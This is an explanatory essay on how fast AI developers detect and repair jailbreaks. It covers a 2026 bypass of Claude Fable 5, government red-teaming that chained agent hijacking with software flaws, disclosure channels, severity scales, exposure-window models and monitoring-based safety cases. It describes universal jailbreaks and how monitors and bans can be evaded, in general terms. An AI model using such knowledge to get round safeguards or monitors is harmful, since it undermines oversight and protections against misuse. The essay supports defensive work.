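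The requirements in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI depend more on the effect of a change. A developer that signs the Code has to update its report on a model if it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has changed what the model can do. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it has to complete the new assessment before release.

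A classifier update that only fixes a gap in what is blocked should strengthen the argument for safety, so it wouldn't normally require a new assessment under the EU code. An update that blocks less might require one, even though the model's weights stay the same. When Anthropic unblocked much of biology in Fable 5, the need for a new assessment would have depended on whether the new classifier still stopped the dangerous requests it had to stop for the safety argument to hold.

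## How long repairs have taken in deployed systems

Few developers publish both the date they learned of a vulnerability and the date they fixed it. Sangfor is unusual in having broken down its 16-hour rounds step by step. For the largest AI companies, the record consists mostly of announcements and news reports, which measure repair times from different starting and ending points. A repair that took a day and one that took three weeks may have involved the same amount of training, or none.

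### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented case is the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5. Besides pointing out software vulnerabilities, the model in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gives these dates, all in 2026:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.
- 12 June: The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic can't check nationality in real time, so it suspends both models for everyone.
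- 26 June: The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The government lifts the controls on both models, and Anthropic announces a new classifier for Fable 5.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services.

During the 18 days the controls lasted, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, checked whether other models could do the same things, and trained the classifier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic and the government were also negotiating. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes talks with the Department of Commerce and plans for further meetings that would include the CIA.

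Anthropic doesn't say when it started and finished training. At Sangfor's pace, 27 complete rounds of retraining would fit into 18 days, so training was probably a small part of the total. The timing also seems to have depended on more than the repair, because the government cleared Mythos 5 to return for some users four days before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

The public had access to Fable 5 with the bypass unfixed for about three days, from 9 to 12 June. Anthropic then withdrew the model, and the new classifier was in place when it came back. The 18 days therefore don't measure how long attackers could use the bypass, because nobody could use the model during that time.

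Those three days were part of the dispute. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive also discussed the matter with US officials. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank, says the government acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". One of Sangfor's rounds would fit into three days, but Anthropic also had to confirm the problem and test a new safeguard for a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

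Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information may be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags than the old one did.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations. It is therefore closer to Peng and colleagues' results on original attacks than to their results on altered ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". That judgement was about the safeguards as a whole, including the version that Amazon had bypassed.

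Outside testers later tried 1,500 attacks on Fable 5, built by combining more than 60 published techniques, and found no universal jailbreak, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They estimated that finding one would cost over $14,200, compared with about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a search for universal jailbreaks could have missed a narrow one like Amazon's.

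### Two readings of its severity

The US government treated the bypass as an emergency and, according to CNAS, used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time. It described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials had received reports from Amazon and several other companies, apparently showing that researchers could get information useful for cyberattacks.

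In Anthropic's tests, however, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. On this reading, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other models wouldn't have provided. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

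The two readings partly concern different questions. Anthropic measured what the technique had produced in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried about what it could produce with more work, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. The Decoder reports that officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for a new government clearing house that could have approved it.

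Anthropic had an interest in finding the bypass harmless, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The government's reading is harder to assess from public evidence. On 26 June, two weeks into the suspension, CNAS wrote that the severity was still contested. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show which reading was right, because it could have accepted Anthropic's reading or only been satisfied with the repair.

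### One business day for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a much faster repair. In July 2025, CAISI began a new kind of security testing with OpenAI on products such as ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

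At first CAISI thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI doesn't say what it changed. It calls the two flaws traditional software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention retraining anything, so it probably fixed ordinary software. Breaking one link in the chain would have been enough to stop the attack. The case is therefore weak evidence about how quickly classifiers or models can be retrained. It does show that a large AI company can assess a serious report and release some kind of fix within a day when the people who find the problem can directly contact the people who can repair it.

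The one-day repair time is also measured from the report, so it excludes the time CAISI spent looking for the flaws. An attacker who had found the same flaws first could have used them for much longer.

### Repeated repairs to biological safeguards

From May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI, trying to find universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 launched in August.

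The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. They led to different kinds of repair:

- OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.
- It fixed faults in how its software enforced its policies.
- It retrained parts of its classifiers, and tested and improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found.

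OpenAI doesn't list retraining the main model among the repairs. It also doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of repair, or how long any repair took. The teams met weekly, but that doesn't establish how fast OpenAI fixed problems. Some of the testing used prototypes, so OpenAI could fix some vulnerabilities before releasing the product.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become much stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off that many warnings would probably have lost access before finishing the attack.

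The institute's testers also had far more access than an outsider would. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and use versions of the main model with some guardrails removed. This probably helped them find each vulnerability faster, so a developer without such testers might take longer to make the same number of repairs.

### Slow and unconfirmed repairs

Retraining a classifier isn't always enough. In 2025, government testers also found a new universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards, which standard detection tools missed. Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. CyberScoop doesn't report how long that took, but a new design has to go through broader testing than an updated classifier, so such a repair could easily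 take months even if the main model stays the same.

No outside result confirms whether the spring 2026 repair of GPT-5.5 worked, so it has no confirmed end date. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed system prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

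Six hours is less than half the time Sangfor takes to retrain its classifier. According to Anthropic's model card, which CNAS cites, UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Few attackers have the skill of these expert testers, but a developer still can't assume that its next repair will last longer than it took to make.

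Some small corrections have been quick. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system fell back to the weaker model. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time he published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* in Understanding AI that week. Anthropic may have changed a threshold, added an exception or released a new classifier. The broader correction, which unblocked much of biology, came on 7 August, 59 days after the launch.

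In the longest gap in the record, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors; no jailbreak was involved. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Anthropic risk report that disclosed this. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the number of exchanges overstates how many people could have misused the gap. Turning on an existing classifier requires no training, so the 11 months don't measure how fast Anthropic can retrain one. A developer that measured only its retraining speed would miss this kind of failure.

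### How reports reach developers

Many repairs begin with a report from outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company judge the finding by criteria the researcher can't see, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

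After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay them. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten the wait for reports that arrive at night or on weekends.

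These channels can't help with jailbreaks that people keep to themselves or share only with each other. Anthropic said in a May 2025 document that it paid outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of them. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one GPU) for its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, and says it will continue the search after release.

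Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the vulnerability without telling him, but he had no way to know whether or when it did.

Google and Meta, like xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's reason is that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses that only a change to the model would fix, but reports of these can still be useful because the developer can block the technique with a classifier in the meantime.

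Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, despite FAR.AI's contacts with them, developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act. Fear of lawsuits may make this worse, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

The secrecy also helps explain why so few repair times are public. A researcher who has signed one of these agreements can't say when a company received a report or whether the jailbreak still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take in reports, pass them to every affected developer and publish the average time to fix for each model. In July 2026 university researchers released an early version of the reporting part, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports to CERT/CC, an organisation that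 has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

### Deciding which reports are urgent

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which to fix first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

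| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack or target it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
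| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would probably have scored at or near the bottom of the scale, while the government's response would have suited a jailbreak near the top.

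People can raise a jailbreak's provisional severity level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that no fix will be available soon because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It sets no deadline in hours or days for a complete repair at any level.

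The scale has to be used with some caution. A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because the person who reported it keeps quiet, but someone else may still find it. Measuring capability gain also takes work, because the developer has to try the same task on other models and tools. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence, much longer than a developer could wait during an attack.

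CNAS proposed a similar set of criteria for the government. It mainly adds depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during a long conversation or an agent's extended task. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria very similar to Anthropic's, and the score for capability gain limits the overall rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system before then.

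### How often new model versions appear

If a developer saves a repair for its next model version, the time between versions limits how soon users get it. The following incomplete list of dates from 2026 gives a rough idea of that interval.

| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Released 9 June |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Released 1 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | In use by December |
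| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Out by 24 April |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | In limited preview by 29 June |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Listed under 17 November |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) gives the date for GPT-5.5, and Mascellino's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (2026) gives the date for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first offered Sol only to a vetted group, at the US government's request, so most users waited longer for any improvements in it. The November date comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* mentions Fable 5.2.

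Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and the report on GPT-5.6 Sol came about nine weeks after the one on GPT-5.5. These versions came much more often than the one or two major releases a year that Arif and colleagues described in 2025, although some of them may not count as major. If holes are found at an even rate over an 84-day cycle and are fixed only in the next version, the average wait for a fix is 42 days. The fix for a hole found late in the cycle may have to go into the version after that, because the developer needs time to train and test it.

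These dates don't show how often developers repeat pretraining, because developers seldom say whether a new version involved it. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic must have trained Fable 5.1 on some newer text. But it could have done that by continuing to train existing weights instead of repeating pretraining. A correction to a pretraining filter might therefore have to wait through several versions.

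Classifier updates can also follow the model release schedule. OpenAI introduced cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.2 and refined them in later releases, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's August biology update changed only the classifier, yet it arrived about 70% of the way through the period between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 releases. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Atlas users a retrained model without waiting for a new generation of GPT.

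## When repair time decides how much harm is done

Whether a repair takes a day or several weeks matters more for some threats than for others. Someone who needs one answer may get it before the developer notices the jailbreak, while someone who needs a month of help may lose access partway through. A simple model with illustrative, not measured, numbers shows how large the difference can be.

### A model of the exposure window

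The exposure window $W$ is the time from the first use of a bypass until an update closes it. It consists of the detection time $D$ and the repair time $R$:

$$W = D + R$$

Suppose people find new bypasses at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. The chance that at least one is open at a given moment is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda W}$$

If new bypasses appear at random, one every 30 days on average, and each stays open for 5 days, the chance that at least one is open at any given time is about 15%. If each stays open for 60 days, the chance is about 86%.

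A faster repair shortens only $R$. If the developer takes 30 days to notice a bypass, cutting the repair from 60 days to 3 lowers the chance from about 95% to 67%, and even an instant repair would leave it at 63%.

A long project needs a different calculation. Suppose an attacker needs $T$ days of unbroken access through a single bypass. Suppose also that the windows vary in length around an average of $W$ and follow an exponential distribution, in which short windows are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that a given window lasts long enough is

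$$e^{-T/W}$$

For a 30-day project, this is about 0.2% when the average window is 5 days and 61% when it is 60 days. The table applies both formulas to four combinations of detection and repair time, again assuming one new bypass every 30 days.

| Detection | Repair | Chance that a bypass is open now | Windows that last a day | Windows that last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 days | 15% | 82% | 0.2% |
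| 30 days | 3 days | 67% | 97% | 40% |
| 2 days | 58 days | 86% | 98% | 61% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 95% | 99% | 72% |

The one-day column hardly changes, because nearly every window is long enough for a quick attack, but the 30-day column changes a lot. That large change appears only when detection and repair are both fast.

A developer can also build stronger safeguards so that bypasses appear less often. Halving the rate at which they appear lowers the chance that one is open by as much as halving the window does, because that chance depends only on the product $\lambda W$. But shortening the window does far more against the long project. Cutting the average window from 10 days to 5 reduces the share of windows that last 30 days from 5% to 0.2%, a factor of 20, whereas halving the rate of bypasses only halves the number of such windows.

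### Where the assumptions fail

One bypass a month is a guess. The true rate depends on how many people are looking for bypasses and how hard they are to find. The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but some models took its experts longer than before. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures measure expert working time, so they don't translate directly into bypasses per month. Sangfor's classifier faced a new threat about every four days. At that rate, even a 5-day repair window would leave a 71% chance that at least one threat is unpatched. Many of Sangfor's threats were much narrower than a universal jailbreak, though.

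Bypasses also tend to arrive in clusters, because once someone finds a trick, others try variations on it. Patching one bypass achieves little if the others in its cluster still work.

The model assumes that the developer eventually notices every bypass, but some attackers keep theirs secret. Suppose nine bypasses in ten stay open for 5 days on average, and the tenth, kept secret, stays open for an average of 300. The average window rises to 34.5 days, the chance that at least one is open rises to 68%, and about 9% of windows last at least 30 days, instead of 0.2%. Almost all of those long windows come from secret bypasses. The average repair time can therefore look excellent even when a few slow repairs account for nearly all the opportunities for a long project. However, fewer people have access to a secret bypass, so the 68% is the chance that somebody has access, not that a particular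 attacker does.

If half of the patches fail and the attacker immediately gets back in with a small change to the prompt, the average window doubles from 5 days to 10.

The requirement for unbroken access through one bypass is probably the most optimistic assumption. An attacker who knows several can switch when one closes. If the attacker knew every open bypass, the average period of continuous access would be

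$$\frac{e^{\lambda W}-1}{\lambda}$$

which is 5.4 days for a 5-day window but 192 days for a 60-day window. Switching is therefore of little use when repairs are fast, because there is seldom another bypass to switch to.

Attackers could also resume many projects after an interruption. An attacker who did so would need about 195 days to accumulate 30 days of access with 5-day windows, and 35 days with 60-day windows. Fast repair would then delay the project by months instead of preventing it, but the delay may be enough to make the attacker give up or get caught.

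Finally, the formulas give every bypass the same weight. But a jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little to the danger, as Tom's Hardware points out, because black-market services already offer this. A developer that included every such bypass in $\lambda$ would overstate the danger.

### How many answers the attacker needs

Peng and colleagues argue for rapid response only when failures are what they call low-stakes. If each harmful answer does only a little damage, the developer has time to patch the vulnerability before the damage adds up, but rapid response alone isn't enough when one answer can directly cause great harm. The safety of relying on it therefore depends mainly on whether an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, each building on the last, or only a few.

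Their argument also depends on who finds a jailbreak first and how they use it. Most people who discover jailbreaks may be harmless, and if they use the same methods as malicious users, their attempts give the developer an early warning. Someone might first use a new trick to make the model swear, and the developer could patch the flaw before anyone asks about weapons. The developer gets no such warning if an attacker is the first to use the trick and starts with the most dangerous request.

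In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assumes that a small group of non-experts would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, because they would get stuck repeatedly and need advice each time. Redwood thinks it is less likely that between 1 and 30 very good answers would be enough, but says the disagreement over how many are needed could be decisive.

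The number of requests matters because a developer can ban the person as well as patch the jailbreak. Redwood Research imagines a monitoring system that flags the most suspicious 0.1% of requests for people to review. If the system catches a given harmful request only 5% of the time, and the attacker needs 100 of them, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

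With the same monitoring, the chance is only 40% for an attacker who needs ten answers and 5% for one who needs a single answer.

This calculation assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the attacker, but a jailbreak that fools a monitor once will probably fool it again. Redwood Research therefore recommends combining several different monitors, some of which see only the question, only the answer, or a paraphrase. An attacker would have to fool all of them repeatedly, with little chance to practise before losing the account.

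Large numbers of attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Redwood Research suggests that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into bioweapon attempts that used a developer's models, the developer must shut down access or make its monitoring much more reliable.

A patch closes one bypass for everybody. Banning an attacker keeps them from using the other bypasses too, at least until they get another account. Monitoring also shortens detection time, because each attacker it catches may reveal a jailbreak the developer didn't know about.

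### A safety case built on response time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. It measures safeguards by how much time they add to an attempt at misuse. The case depends on whether this added time, together with the developer's response to new jailbreaks, keeps expected harm below a set limit.

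The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer hires skilled testers to find out how much the safeguards slow such a person down, and gives them a representative list of harmful requests. It tracks the hours each tester spends and how many requests they have got answered so far, then uses these records to estimate $E(r)$, the time needed to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests.

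Suppose an attacker could make use of $Q$ answers a day from a model without safeguards. Getting $r$ answers would take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same point later:

$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the attacker's chance of success after a given time. If getting 100 answers would take 20 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another 40, then 60 days of work gives the attacker the same chance as 20 days would without them. Many attackers would give up between day 20 and day 60. The developer estimates how long attackers persist, how many try each year and how much damage a success would do, and combines these into an expected annual harm. It then subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist.

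The calculation counts each ban as extra time. Banning the testers would waste hours they could spend looking for jailbreaks, so the system only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty for methods the team can't legally try.

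The hypothetical developer retrains both the classifiers and the main model every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. Sangfor's 16-hour rounds suggest that daily retraining is feasible for a classifier. Retraining a frontier model every day is much more ambitious, and none of the developers that have described their model updates report doing it nearly that often.

Clymer and colleagues noticed that an ordinary test would understate the benefit of these daily patches. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on the whole list of requests in one sitting, but a real attacker needs time to act on the answers and, in their example, benefits from at most three a day, so the patch arrives after only a few useful answers. In the test, the developer therefore runs the patching process after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare,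 the developer can make variations of each one and give them to several testers to get more evidence about how well patches work.

The safety case also needs a limit on how long the developer can take if the regular patches aren't enough. Clymer and colleagues choose one month, which they say is arbitrary. Within that month, the developer has to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access to the model.

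A simulation of the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, tests whether a month is short enough. Attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the speed they would have had without safeguards. With the example settings, the expected annual harm takes three months to rise above the limit, because even attackers with unrestricted access need time to finish.

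This gives the developer a margin of two months, but detection has to fit within that margin if the month begins only when the developer notices the problem. To notice problems quickly, the hypothetical developer has testers search social media and black markets throughout the deployment. It also buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

The three-month figure depends on invented settings, and Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse. That assumption could easily be wrong if the jailbreak becomes widely known, and the limit would then be reached sooner. For harms that take hours or a few days, they say a developer probably couldn't respond in time, and they leave that problem open.

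### Four threats compared

The value of a fast update depends on how long the attacker needs help, whether the model already contains the necessary knowledge, and whether that knowledge is likely to change.

| Threat | What faster repair achieves | Most useful kind of update |
|---|---|---|
| Quick cyberattack | Fewer repeat attacks, but little protection against the first | Strong classifiers before release, then fast updates |
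| Long weapons project | Can interrupt the project or delay it by months | Classifier updates within days, together with bans |
| Newly published hazard | Shortens the period in which no rule covers the subject | An edited policy or retrained classifier |
| Stable body of old knowledge | Very little, if the model never learned the material | A data filter, applied before pretraining |

Even a 5-day window gives an attacker ample time for a cyberattack that takes a few hours. The attacker can also wait for a new bypass. If one appears every 30 days on average, the chance of at least one within 90 days is 95%, however fast the developer repairs them. The attacker still has to learn about it, but faster patching doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to make bypasses rarer, and the owners of the target systems have to fix the vulnerabilities that the attacker would use.

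Large-scale cybercrime is different because the damage comes from many small attacks. Redwood Research estimates that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful requests below about 100,000. If criminals used a bypass at a steady rate until it was fixed, fixing it in 5 days instead of 60 would prevent about 92% of the harmful requests made through it. But the estimate assumes that the model mainly saves hackers labour. It fits poorly if the model can find and exploit serious vulnerabilities better than most experts, because a few requests could then do a great deal of damage.

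Classifiers that can be retrained quickly are most useful against a long weapons project. The attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, so the developer has many chances to notice, patch the jailbreak and ban the account. This reasoning is strongest for the novices in the safety case. A well-funded group could pay experts to find several jailbreaks and keep them secret, and detection time would then matter more than repair time.

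Redwood Research proposes supplementing classifiers by removing biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. People who need that material could use a second model fine-tuned on it, at perhaps five times the price and after showing identification such as a passport. Data removal, which is slow to revise, would protect the service that everyone can use, and faster safeguards such as classifiers would have to cover only a small, identifiable group. This arrangement would work less well if customers could fine-tune the models themselves, because they could add knowledge that the monitoring models lack.

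Exposure to a newly published hazard begins when the information comes out, because nobody has to invent a jailbreak. Suppose a developer takes 30 days to recognise the danger and 3 days to edit the written policy that its classifier reads, leaving the subject unprotected for 33 days. If the developer instead waited another 84 days for the next model, as long as the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the subject would be unprotected for 114 days. Even a new filter on the training data wouldn't be enough, since a model can use a document that someone puts in the prompt.

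A broad classifier may not need an update to cover a new hazard. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology blocked, which would have covered most new biology papers on the day they appeared. Because that protection came from rules broad enough to block harmless questions too, narrowing them in August made it more important for Anthropic to notice new hazards quickly.

Repair speed matters least when the dangerous knowledge is old and stable. If the dangerous facts about a weapon have been known for decades, a filter that takes months to apply won't be out of date when the new model is ready. The developer still needs a classifier to cover those facts at least until the new model replaces the old one.

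Filtering requires the developer to separate dangerous facts from useful ones. Three months before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Clymer and colleagues considered the effectiveness of filtering an open question, partly because so much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. The results O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* are encouraging, but they don't settle which facts the developer of a much more capable model should filter out.

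### What a patch can't reach

An attacker keeps any answers collected before a patch. If an attacker needed 100 answers and had 60 when the bypass closed, how useful those 60 are depends on which 40 are missing. The attacker might find the rest in a textbook or get them from a weaker model, or might have no way past a step that the model hadn't yet explained.

The developer can still try to find the person who used a jailbreak before the patch. Redwood Research suggests searching recent requests for any that resemble a newly reported jailbreak. The developer could then ban the person and, if necessary, inform the police. This requires the developer to have kept the records, and users to accept that people may read some of what they write. If an attack has already begun, the developer may be unable to do anything useful, and society has to limit the damage in other ways. Clymer and colleagues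 give the example of using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before anyone attacks them.

Copies of the weights are an even harder case. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker can keep using the old one, where the bypass still works. The exposure window therefore never ends. As $W$ grows without limit, $e^{-T/W}$ approaches 1, so an attacker has time to finish a project of any length. The developer also has no account to ban and no record of requests to search. Redwood Research says its proposals don't help with such models.

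The same is true if someone steals the weights of a hosted model. The thief then has everything the model learned, without the separate safeguards. The safety case depends on this not happening. It assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data is more useful in these cases, even if it delayed the model by months, because the weights the attacker copies never contained that material. A classifier offers no protection if the copy runs without it, even if the developer can retrain it in 16 hours. Since the developer can't repair the copy, the comparison depends on how much work it takes to put the knowledge back, not on how quickly each safeguard can be repaired.

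O'Brien and colleagues think computing power would be a small part of that work. Someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, so even the resistance they measured isn't large in absolute terms. They expect the harder part to be collecting good training material on the dangerous subject, which may take money and expert help. They also say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such material relates to how dangerous the resulting model is.

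A hosted model's classifiers can't stop people from using another developer's open-weight model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If that is still roughly right, a perfectly maintained classifier might keep a dangerous ability from an attacker for about a year, until an open-weight model has the same ability. To prevent access for longer, that model's developers would have to remove the underlying knowledge before releasing the weights.
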